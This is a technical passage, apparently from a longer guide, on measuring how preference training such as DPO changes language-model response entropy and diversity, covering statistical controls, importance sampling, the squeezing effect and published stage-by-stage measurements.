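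Related prompts need the same care. Several questions about one passage, or one question in several languages, form a cluster whose changes may be similar. Miller's standard error for clusters is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the change on prompt $i$ and $c$ runs over the clusters. If the eight prompts were really four pairs of paraphrases (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), the standard error would be 2.6 nats. The effect can be much larger. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that allowing for clusters raised the standard error of a single model's score from 0.44 to 1.34.

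Trainers often have several checkpoints to compare. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to several models, using a single F-test to check whether any of their averages differ. With two models, the test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 95% interval for the paired difference excludes zero. The paper's cluster model assumes that all questions in a cluster are equally correlated, whereas Miller's formula takes the correlations from the data. The two methods are therefore worth comparing if some clusters are much more repetitive than others.

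### Why the old responses are not enough

Generating responses takes far more time than scoring them, so a trainer might want to keep the old model's responses and compute their NLL under the new model. Writing $p$ for the old model and $q$ for the new one, the average of these NLLs is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y\mid x)\big] = H_p(x) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never below the old model's entropy. If a trainer used the cross-entropy as the "after" measurement, entropy would never appear to fall, except through sampling noise, even if training had lowered it.

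This shortcut can be misleading. In the earlier toy model example, a reward of 1 for A1 at $\beta=1$ lowered the entropy from 1.609 to 1.206 nats, a fall of 0.40. The old model's responses have an average NLL of 1.733 nats under the new model, so the shortcut gives a rise of 0.12.

Summing the new model's token entropies along the old responses doesn't solve the problem either. In the toy model this gives 1.361 nats, which correctly shows a fall but understates it, because the old responses reach B more often than the new model's would. Scoring the chosen responses in a preference dataset has a similar flaw. *LLM Probability Concentration* likewise distinguishes perplexity, which measures how well a model fits a given set of texts, from the breadth of what the model itself generates.

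Reweighting can correct the mismatch in principle. This method, called importance sampling, multiplies each old response's contribution by how much likelier the response has become:

$$H_q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\,\big(-\log q(y\mid x)\big)\right].$$

The formula is exact if the old model can produce every response the new one can, but the number of samples needed grows very quickly as the models diverge. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$ samples are necessary and sufficient for reliable estimates in general, provided the log weight is usually close to its mean under $q$. If $p$ is the reference model, this is the KL divergence RLHF penalises, and many trainers already record it. The rule gives about 150 samples per prompt at 5 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats.

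KL divergence adds up over tokens, so even a mild change in the model makes it impractical to reweight long responses from the old one. Suppose the old model picks each token from two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and training sharpens them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.037 nats per token. Estimating the new model's entropy from reweighted old responses then takes about 40 samples for 100-token responses and about 60,000 for 300-token responses. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of these counts, and only loosely here, because the log of the weight has a standard deviation of about 4 nats at 300 tokens. With eight fresh 300-token responses from the new model, the standard error would be 4 nats on an entropy of 97.5 nats.

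Chatterjee and Diaconis prove essentially the same requirement for a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights. They also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled values. A related diagnostic is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ for weights $w$, which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single response dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its link to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. A low effective sample size is a clear sign that the estimate may be unreliable, but a high one can be misleading.

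Suppose training raises the probability of one stock reply from 0.001 to 0.9 and scales down all other responses equally. If we sample eight responses from the old model, there is a 99% chance that none of them is the stock reply. Their weights are then all equal, and the effective sample size is 8, the maximum. If the other responses have an entropy of 50 nats among themselves, the new model's entropy is 5.3 nats, but the variant that divides by the sum of the weights gives about 52.

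Reweighting is still reasonable between neighbouring checkpoints, or for very short answers, if the recorded KL is well below 1 nat per response. Over a complete run of preference training, fresh samples are safer.

### Testing the procedure on a known change

As a negative control, a trainer can first draw two independent sets of responses from the same checkpoint and treat them as "before" and "after". The true difference in entropy is zero, so the 95% interval for the difference should include zero about 95% of the time. A clear difference points to a fault in the software or the settings.

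A positive control needs two models whose entropies ought to differ. The method of Omura and colleagues, H-DPO, provides them, because its constant $\alpha$ multiplies the entropy part of the KL penalty. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/\alpha}\;e^{\,r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}.$$

With $\alpha$ below 1, the exponent $1/\alpha$ sharpens the reference model's distribution over whole responses. In the toy model with no reward, $\alpha = 0.8$ lowers the effective number of responses from 5 to 4.5, and $\alpha = 1.2$ raises it to 5.3. Training requires only one change to the DPO loss, the extra $\alpha$ in front of the policy's log-ratio:

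$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\alpha\,\Delta_\pi - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\big].$$

Here $\Delta_\pi$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response under the model being trained, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model.

Changing $\beta$ instead would be a poorer control, because weighting the reward more heavily can raise or lower entropy, depending on which responses receive high reward.

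Omura and colleagues started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B and trained it on UltraFeedback with each value of $\alpha$, keeping the other settings fixed. They then measured entropy per token as described earlier, from 25 responses to each of 200 test prompts, at temperature 1 and with at most 512 tokens per response. The full results, in nats per token, were:

| $\alpha$ | Entropy per token | Difference from DPO |
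|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.977 | −0.346 |
| 0.9 | 1.113 | −0.210 |
| 0.95 | 1.223 | −0.100 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1.323 | |
| 1.1 | 1.483 | +0.160 |
| 1.2 | 1.718 | +0.395 |

Entropy rises with each increase in $\alpha$, so this protocol passes the control. The loss does not guarantee that result because, like ordinary DPO, it does not constrain the policy on responses outside the data. The table has no error bars, and although the study trained with three random seeds, it doesn't report how much entropy varied between them. It also omits the SFT model's entropy, so the results show the effect of $\alpha$ but not whether ordinary DPO raised or lowered entropy.

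The smallest steps can be used to test sensitivity. If the per-prompt difference between the models at $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.95$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, including sampling noise, 200 prompts give about an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1-nat gap. A procedure that can't separate those two models is unlikely to detect a similarly small effect from a change in the data.

### Checking a cheaper proxy

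Once the full procedure works, a trainer may want a proxy that takes less compute for routine monitoring, such as an estimate from fewer samples, greedy NLL or a surface measure. To check the proxy, the trainer takes a subset of perhaps 100 prompts, draws many responses, say 64, to each from several checkpoints, and uses the resulting entropy as the reference. If the proxy also uses random responses, they should be separate from those 64, because shared samples introduce the same errors into both estimates and make the agreement look better than it is.

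The next step is to plot the estimated change against the number of samples. For unbiased estimators of response entropy, the average over repeated subsamples stays flat, and only the scatter shrinks. For estimates that count answers, the curve usually climbs until the samples cover most of the answers. *LLM Probability Concentration* suggests that ratios between models are less affected by this underestimation than absolute values, because the bias is similar when the models have output spaces of similar size. But preference training can shrink the output space, which makes the bias larger for the model before training. If a model goes from 50 equally likely answers to two, its entropy falls by 3.22 nats. With ten samples, the plug-in estimate can't exceed 2.30 nats before training and averages 0.64 after, so the measured fall averages at most 1.66.

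The last step is to check whether the proxy ranks the checkpoints in the same order as the reference. A random ordering of three checkpoints would match the reference one time in six, so a match is weak evidence. With five checkpoints, it would match one time in 120. The differences between the reference values also have to be larger than the errors in those differences, or the reference order is partly noise.

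Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, in four runs that differed in the size and sign of an entropy bonus. They compared entropy during training with N-gram diversity (the product of distinct-1 to distinct-5) on responses to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.88 across the runs.

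That is encouraging, but a correlation along a training run can be high just because both quantities drift in the same direction. Correlating the changes between successive checkpoints would be a stricter test. Surface measures have failed in other studies. *LLM Probability Concentration* finds that lexical diversity correlates poorly with the branching factor. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a case on story prompts where two diversity measures moved in opposite directions. From the base model to the post-trained model, a measure based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A proxy that worked on one kind of training or prompt may need checking again on another, especially since greedy NLL can also move in the opposite direction from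 entropy.

### Which training stage lowers entropy most

Only a few developers release checkpoints from every stage of training, so there are few stage-by-stage measurements. *LLM Probability Concentration* measured the branching factor on a story-writing task, using 50 responses per prompt of at most 1,024 tokens each, sampled at temperature 1 and top-$p$ 0.9. The checkpoints came from OLMo-2, an openly released family of models, and from a public pipeline by RLHFlow and OpenRLHF. The pipeline includes versions trained with DPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF).

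| Models | Change with SFT | Change with preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo-2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow | 4.05 to 2.35 (−42%) | 2.35 to 2.17 (−8%), with either DPO or PPO |

SFT had the larger effect in the 7B model and in the RLHFlow pipeline, while DPO had the larger effect in the 13B model. The paper describes the RLHFlow result as consistent with the OLMo-2 trend, but it matches only the smaller OLMo-2 model. Iterative DPO, which collects new preferences on the updated model's responses and refreshes the reference model, reduced the branching factor less than ordinary DPO. The suggested reason is that fresh responses expose the model to possibilities that a fixed dataset leaves out, but the experiment did not test this.

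The story task has only 11 plots. Fifty responses per plot reduce sampling noise, but not the uncertainty about how the result would change with other plots. In the RLHFlow pipeline, entropy per token fell from about 1.40 to 0.85 nats with SFT, and then to 0.77 with DPO. A paired test on 11 plots would distinguish the DPO drop from zero only if the drop's standard deviation across plots were below about 0.12 nats. The effect of SFT is much too large for this to be a concern, but the small effect of DPO, and its apparent equality with PPO's effect, are less certain.

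Percentage drops in branching factor are also hard to compare across model families, because they depend on how long the tokens are. If each token were twice as long and had twice the entropy, branching factors of 4 and 2 would become 16 and 4, and a drop of 50% would become one of 75%. The ratio of the entropies per token would be 2 in both cases, so it is better for comparing families. *LLM Probability Concentration* treats the ratio of branching factors within a family as independent of the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because both models share it. Sharing a tokenizer makes the comparison within a family fair, but the size of the ratio still depends on token length.

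The models are a narrow sample as well. Of the families in the study, OLMo-2 showed the mildest overall effect of alignment, so its stages may not be typical. The RLHFlow results come from one recipe, which the paper presents as a case study. Top-$p$ at 0.9 also removes the least likely tokens from every model, so the results leave out any entropy that training removed from that tail.

Karouzos and colleagues studied a newer family, Olmo 3, at 7 billion parameters. They gave 15 tasks to checkpoints from two lines of models, Think (which reasons before answering) and Instruct, and drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 with top-$p$ at 0.95. Their main measure is the average distance between sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, so it measures variety among final answers and not entropy. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

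| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO appears to reduce diversity only slightly in the Think line but substantially in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to data composition, and point out that SFT had left little diversity in the Think line for DPO to remove. A stage's share of the total diversity loss therefore depends on the stages before it, and a small drop at the DPO stage doesn't show that DPO would have little effect on a more varied model. The two lines also aren't independent, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint. It recovered some of the diversity already lost, so −38% is the combined result of two rounds of fine-tuning.

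Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely wrong answers. Its entropy over answers is 1.84 nats. If training makes it right 90% of the time and leaves the mix of wrong answers unchanged, the entropy falls to 0.56 nats, even though there is only one correct answer. To separate this effect from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct responses alone. The drop in diversity was still 83% as large on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, but only 38% as large on MBPP, a set of programming problems. A trainer can do the same on any task with checkable answers by estimating entropy separately for the correct responses.

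### Prompts inside and outside the training domain

The measured change in entropy also depends on how close the prompts are to the training data. During their mathematics training, Jin and colleagues tracked entropy on two sets of prompts, AIME 2024 problems and IFEval instructions. They divided each value by the model's entropy on the same prompts before training. The ratio fell and then levelled off on both sets, but it fell further on the mathematics problems.

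This is indirect evidence about preference training. The entropy in this experiment is the model's uncertainty about the prompt tokens, not about its responses. Like token entropy along an old response, it depends on text the model did not write. The training also rewarded correct answers instead of using preference pairs. Response entropy under DPO may plausibly follow the same pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

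The pattern may not hold everywhere. The Think models of Karouzos and colleagues learned mainly from reasoning traces, but they lost 78% of their diversity on PRISM, which tests for a range of views on contested topics, compared with an average of 62% across all tasks. This doesn't directly conflict with the result of Jin and colleagues, who used a different measure and training method. But the two results suggest that a trainer can't predict where the loss will be largest from the subject of the training data alone.

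It therefore makes sense to measure entropy on at least two sets of prompts, one held out from the preference data and one drawn from the model's intended use, and to report the results separately. If entropy falls mostly on prompts like the training data, averaging over such prompts overstates the drop users will see on other prompts, while averaging over unrelated prompts could miss the drop.

To test whether entropy changed by different amounts in the two sets, the trainer subtracts one average change from the other. The sets contain different prompts, so pairing doesn't help, and the standard errors combine as in the unpaired formula. With changes of −8 and −3 nats and a standard error of 1 nat each, the difference is −5 nats with a standard error of 1.4. The trainer should decide beforehand whether to compare nats or percentages. If the first set started at 80 nats and the second at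 10, the first lost more nats but only 10% of its entropy, while the second lost 30%.

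## How changes in the preference data move entropy

A paired comparison works equally well for two models that start from the same SFT checkpoint and train on different preference data. The datasets can differ in how much labellers agree, which responses they reject, and where the responses come from. Any of these differences can raise or lower entropy, and some of the estimators that need less compute get the direction of the change wrong.

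### Agreement between labellers

A small majority among labellers can remove nearly all of the variety between two responses. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the optimal policy of both RLHF and DPO has

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

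Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share $p$ implies a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimal policy divides that gap by $\beta$. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Agreement | Optimal policy | Entropy (nats) |
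|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.693 |
| 51% | 59.9% / 40.1% | 0.674 |
| 55% | 88.2% / 11.8% | 0.364 |
| 60% | 98.3% / 1.7% | 0.086 |
| 80% | 99.9999% / 0.0001% | 0.00001 |

Slocum and colleagues argue that the same mechanism removes harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms when raters hardly care which is used. The size of this effect depends on $\beta$. A 51% preference for one synonym changes little at $\beta = 0.1$, but at $\beta = 0.01$ it gives a split of 98.2% to 1.8%.

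Agreement can also raise entropy if raters prefer the response that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose the reference model gives two responses with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, so its entropy is 0.199 nats, and 57% of raters prefer the rarer one. The optimal policy then gives them with probabilities 0.53 and 0.47, and its entropy is 0.691 nats. At 70% agreement, the rarer response gets almost all the probability, and the entropy drops to 0.026 nats.

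The average agreement in a dataset is not enough to predict its effect on entropy. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. If every pair were equally contested, each rater would side with the majority 75.5% of the time, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds on every pair by about 77,000. But the disagreement rate would also be 37% if raters were unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and training would then leave the odds unchanged on the evenly split pairs. A trainer needs several labels per pair to tell these cases apart.

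Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed agreement on each pair is 100%. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's grows, so the ratio has no finite optimum. Similar pairs with opposite labels can still limit the ratio if the model can't distinguish them. Otherwise the final entropy depends on when training stops.

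A little label noise should barely change the optimal entropy. If a trainer flips 10% of otherwise unanimous labels, agreement is still 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and $9^{10}$ is about 3.5 billion. An experiment on label noise needs agreement close to 50% to change the optimal entropy visibly.

Slocum and colleagues change the loss instead of the data. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy part of the KL penalty its own weight $\alpha$, much as Omura and colleagues do. If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, setting $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ gives a policy that splits 88% to 12%, with an entropy of 0.36 nats instead of the 0.086 under the standard penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. Slocum and colleagues found that an intermediate $\alpha$ worked best, and suggest that some overweighting of the majority helps when disagreement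 is only noise.

For short answers, a search that covers nearly all of the probability can measure almost exactly how a change in agreement affects entropy. Counting samples is less sensitive. Ten samples from the 98.3% policy contain only the majority answer 84% of the time, so the plug-in estimate is usually zero, as it would be at 80% agreement. When only two responses are possible, the NLL of the more likely one always moves in the same direction as entropy, because both fall as its probability rises.

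Changes in entropy are hard to detect when responses are long. Suppose raters disagree about whether the tone should be formal or informal, and training moves the model from an even split to 98.3% formal. Response entropy falls by 0.61 nats, out of perhaps 100. If a single NLL has a standard deviation of 10 nats and each model gives four responses per prompt, a trainer would need over 1,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, even if the true change were the same on every prompt. The trainer could detect the shift in tone with a few dozen responses by sorting them into formal and informal and counting each group.

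### Pushing a response down

The optimal policy describes where training would end. The path there depends on gradient steps, and steps that lower a response's probability have an odd side effect. Take a model with three possible responses, whose probabilities $p_k$ come from a softmax over scores $z_k$. One gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of response $j$ changes the scores by

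$$z_k \leftarrow z_k + p_k \quad (k\ne j), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + p_j - 1.$$

Every other response gains in score by its own probability, so the likeliest of them gains the most. A step that raises response $j$ has the opposite signs. Starting from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.898 nats, the entropy after one step is:

| Response | After pushing it up | After pushing it down |
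|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.728 | 0.977 |
| 0.3 | 0.891 | 0.620 |
| 0.1 | 1.084 | 0.690 |

Pushing down the least likely response gives probabilities of 0.710, 0.263 and 0.026. The most likely response was twice as likely as the second most likely and is now 2.7 times as likely, even though the step targeted neither. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. Pushing down the most likely response instead makes the distribution more even.

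This explains why results from reinforcement learning can seem to contradict the squeezing effect. Jin and colleagues attribute the loss of entropy in their runs mainly to positively rewarded tokens, and negative samples tend to keep entropy up. In reinforcement learning, the penalised responses are sampled from the model being trained, so a response with probability 0.6 can be penalised six times as often as one with probability 0.1. In a preference dataset, the rejected response may come from another model, and the model being trained might almost never produce it.

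Drawing the responses from the model is not enough to make negative samples raise entropy. For very small steps, penalising the answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 changes entropy by +0.134, −0.190 and −0.238 nats per unit of step size, respectively. Weighted by these probabilities, the changes sum to zero, so giving every draw the same penalty has no effect on entropy on average. Negative samples raise entropy when they penalise answers the model favours, as on a hard problem where it keeps making the same mistake. Entropy falls when the favoured answer is correct and only rarer answers are penalised.

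### Squeezing in DPO

DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down at the same time. In the three-response model, the side effects of these two pushes on the third response's score cancel exactly. The step adds to the chosen response's score and subtracts the same amount from the rejected response's score, so responses outside the pair keep their relative probabilities.

The cancellation fails for real text because the model predicts one token at a time. The two responses share a context only until their first differing token. After that, DPO lowers the probability of each rejected token in a context where it raises no other token, and the squeezing effect sharpens the next-token distribution there. Since all contexts share the model's parameters, the sharpening can spread to text the model actually generates.

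*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, connects the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already easy to tell from the chosen ones. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a factor that shrinks as the model learns the pair, but the study finds that this often does not reduce the rejected response's contribution enough. The DPO formula suggests that this happens because the factor starts at one half for every pair, however unlikely the rejected text already is under the reference model. The factor is $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, where the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the pair's log-probability difference since the start of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference has to grow by 22 nats before the factor falls to 0.1.

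In the experiments behind the squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland tracked many responses while training language models with DPO. Both the chosen and the rejected responses lost probability, while the probability of the most likely next token, measured along a fixed text, rose. This rise fits the squeezing account. But the model may never write that text, so the rise alone does not show that response entropy fell.

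Ren's remedy, dataset extension, first fine-tunes the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then runs DPO as usual. The three-response model shows how this could help. Raising the least likely response by one step and then lowering it by two leaves probabilities of 0.652, 0.308 and 0.039. The top response is then 2.1 times as likely as the runner-up instead of 2.7, and the entropy is 0.769 nats instead of 0.690. Part of the entropy difference comes from the rejected response, which ends at 0.039 instead of 0.026. Ren judges the method by win rates against the usual pipeline. Win rates measure answer quality, so the effect on entropy needs a separate test with fresh samples from both models.

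### Smoothing as a rival explanation

Chosen responses can also lose probability during DPO for reasons other than squeezing. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning* (2026), from Apple, traces the problem partly to a mismatch in the normalising sum $Z(x)$ between the learned model and the optimal one. Because the DPO loss omits this sum, it determines only the ratio of a pair's two probabilities, not their overall level.

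Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information Distribution*, study the change from the reference model to the trained one as a distribution in its own right. The differential information distribution (DID) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one:

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

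They motivate it with Bayes' rule. Suppose the trained model is the reference model conditioned on the response having some property, such as being safe. Then the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model is proportional to the probability that the response has the property. So $q$ reflects which responses have the property, regardless of how likely the reference model was to produce them.

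The first version of *Differential Information* (2025) uses the entropy of the DID to explain why chosen responses become less likely during training. On its account, the DID should have lower entropy than the reference model if training concentrates probability on the reference model's likeliest responses, and higher entropy if training spreads probability more widely. Chosen responses usually start out fairly likely, so spreading probability would make them less likely. On this reading, a falling likelihood is part of learning preferences that combine many criteria, such as style, helpfulness and safety. The October 2025 revision adds theory and experiments with Qwen3-4B. Its abstract attributes changes in likelihood to a power-law relationship between DIDs instead, and uses DID entropy to explain performance on downstream tasks.

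Comparing the DID's entropy with the reference model's does not reliably distinguish smoothing from sharpening. If training changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the DID is uniform, with the highest entropy possible. For the earlier six-response toy model, that is 1.792 nats, above the reference model's 1.609, although no smoothing has taken place. A reward of 1 for A1 at $\beta = 1$ sharpens the model, lowering its entropy to 1.206 nats, yet the DID's entropy is 1.691, still higher than the reference model's. Won and colleagues offer only a qualitative argument for linking the DID's entropy to smoothing or sharpening, and the toy model is an exception to it.

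### Estimating the entropy of the DID

A trainer can sample from the trained and reference models, but not directly from the DID. Computing the DID's probabilities also requires $Z$, which equals the average of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over responses from the trained model. Won and colleagues tried to estimate $Z$ that way and gave up because the variance was too high.

This is unsurprising given the size of the numbers. They estimate the reference model's response entropy at about 374 nats on UltraFeedback prompts, so a typical value of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is around $10^{162}$. A response with an NLL 10 nats above average counts 22,000 times as much as an average one, so the largest value in the sample determines the result. Much of the true sum also comes from strange responses that the trained model almost never gives. If the two models are identical, $Z$ is the number of possible responses.

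Instead, they trained a further model to imitate the DID. The idea is to form pairs with the trained model's response as chosen and the reference model's as rejected. If both responses are random draws, the chance that $a$ is the chosen one in a pair made up of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{\pi(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)+\pi(b)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right).$$

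A preference loss that uses the new model's log-probability as the reward is lowest when the new model's probabilities are proportional to these ratios. The new model then equals the DID, so the DID's entropy is easy to estimate with the sample average. Won and colleagues sampled four responses of up to 4,096 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts, at temperature 1.

In practice, the training used 40,000 prompts with one greedy response from each model, so the derivation no longer holds. When the two responses differ, the prompt supplies one pair whose winner never changes, and the loss has no finite minimum. The result then depends on how long training runs. The new model also learns from rejected responses, so squeezing could distort the estimate meant to help explain falling likelihoods.

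Won and colleagues also estimated the DID from the preference data alone. At the DPO optimum, it depends only on the preferences and on $\beta$, so they trained a model directly on the original pairs, again without a reference model, and measured its entropy. For Mistral 7B trained on Magpie-Pro, a dataset of synthetic instructions, both methods should estimate the same entropy if DPO has converged:

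| $\beta$ | From the preference data (nats) | From the two models' responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 882 | 426 |
| 0.1 | 694 | 236 |
| 0.05 | 731 | 376 |
| 0.02 | 710 | 334 |

The estimates from the data are roughly two to three times as high. One method used training prompts and the other used unseen ones, but that difference is unlikely to account for a factor of two. The reference model's entropy was between 410 and 420 nats, so by the paper's criterion the values in the first column suggest smoothing, while three of the four in the second suggest sharpening.

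Won and colleagues treat the value of 236 as an outlier. For each prompt, they fitted a line through four responses to check whether the imitating model gave higher probability to responses with higher ratios. The slope had the right sign on only 28% of prompts, compared with 80% for another of their models and about half expected by chance.

Whether the imitating model matches the DID probably matters more than sampling noise, since 4,000 responses should give a reasonably precise average. All these figures are also totals, so a model that writes longer responses will seem to have a more varied DID.

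### Measurements that separate the two readings

The DPO loss and the likelihoods of the pair cannot distinguish squeezing from smoothing. Suppose a model has 33 possible responses, and training could change their probabilities in either of two ways:

| | Before | Squeezing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rejected response | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Most likely response | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
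| Thirty others, in total | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Response entropy (nats) | 2.30 | 1.33 | 2.86 |
| NLL of most likely response | 0.92 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Average NLL of old responses | 2.30 | 2.59 | 2.53 |

The loss on this pair is the same with squeezing and smoothing. Fresh samples show the difference, because response entropy falls by 0.97 nats with squeezing and rises by 0.56 nats with smoothing. The NLL of the most likely response also moves in opposite directions. Scoring the old model's responses does not distinguish the two cases, because their average NLL rises in both, and by slightly more with squeezing.

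For long responses, the trainer should also compare token entropy at equal positions, because a higher total may only reflect longer responses. Reading some samples also helps, since probability can spread to good alternatives or to nonsense.

Another test is to train without the downward pushes. Won and colleagues designed a variant of DPO, DPO-PG, that raises the chosen response and removes any part of the update that would also raise the rejected one. DPO-PG should leave the model with higher response entropy than ordinary DPO if squeezing is the main cause of lost variety, and with lower entropy if ordinary DPO mostly smooths. DPO-PG did worse on most tests of instruction following and better on factual questions, and its DID had a lower estimated entropy than every ordinary DPO run except the outlier. But Won and colleagues report entropy only for the DIDs. Sampling four new responses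 per prompt from the DPO and DPO-PG models would have tested the prediction directly.

The comparison also changes the training method while keeping the data the same, so it does not show that factual preference data sharpen a model or that data with many criteria smooth it. Testing those claims would require applying the same DPO procedure to two datasets.

### Where the training data come from

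Karouzos and colleagues compared whole training pipelines that differ in their data. Olmo 3's Think line loses most of its diversity during SFT, and the Instruct line loses more of its diversity during DPO. Think's SFT uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed. Both lines draw their DPO prompts from the same pool, but Instruct adds multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

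Both lines end with a little over a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data is associated with when and how sharply diversity falls, while the final levels are similar. However, there are only two lines, and they share an SFT checkpoint and finish with the same kind of reinforcement learning, so their final levels might be similar for reasons unrelated to their preference data.

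A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model and keeps 93% of the base model's diversity, so the final level of diversity depends on the training a model receives. RL-Zero also changes the model less in other respects. Its variants answer 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Its stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

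When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning in the Think models, the diversity of the answers stayed about the same, though accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks. Reasoning before answering therefore did not cause the loss of diversity, and changing the output format is not a substitute for changing the data.

The existing results don't establish that preference data caused the drop in entropy at the DPO stage, because the difference between the models could come entirely from their SFT checkpoints. Separating the two effects would take four runs, with each SFT checkpoint trained on each set of preference pairs. If Instruct's pairs reduced entropy more from both checkpoints, the pairs would be responsible.

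The choice of measure matters here because wording and meaning can move apart. Besides embedding distance, Karouzos and colleagues report the Vendi score, an effective number of dissimilar responses. To compute it for $K$ responses, one builds a matrix of their pairwise similarities, divides it by $K$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

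The score measures the effective number of responses. It is 1 if the responses are identical and $K$ if they are completely dissimilar. Two responses with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. Averaged over tasks, the score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 at the end of training. On story prompts it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, and on GSM8K the final models had 1.3 effective responses out of 16.

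Over the same stages, the measure based on distinct word sequences stayed level or rose, so a trainer who relied on it would have missed the loss. Response entropy over whole outputs could mislead similarly, because most of a Think model's output is reasoning, which Karouzos and colleagues removed before measuring anything. Semantic entropy over final answers would suit the mathematics tasks. For stories, where every response has a different meaning, a graded measure such as the Vendi score is more informative, although it can't exceed the number of samples.

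### Pairs that reward variety

A trainer can also choose pairs that favour unusual responses. Karouzos and colleagues list this approach, diversity-aware preference optimization, among proposed remedies for collapse. In the three-response model, a DPO step of size 1 that favours the least likely response over the most likely one raises the entropy from 0.898 to 1.091 nats, close to the maximum of $\log 3 = 1.099$. From the same starting point, a step with the opposite preference lowers it to 0.517 nats.

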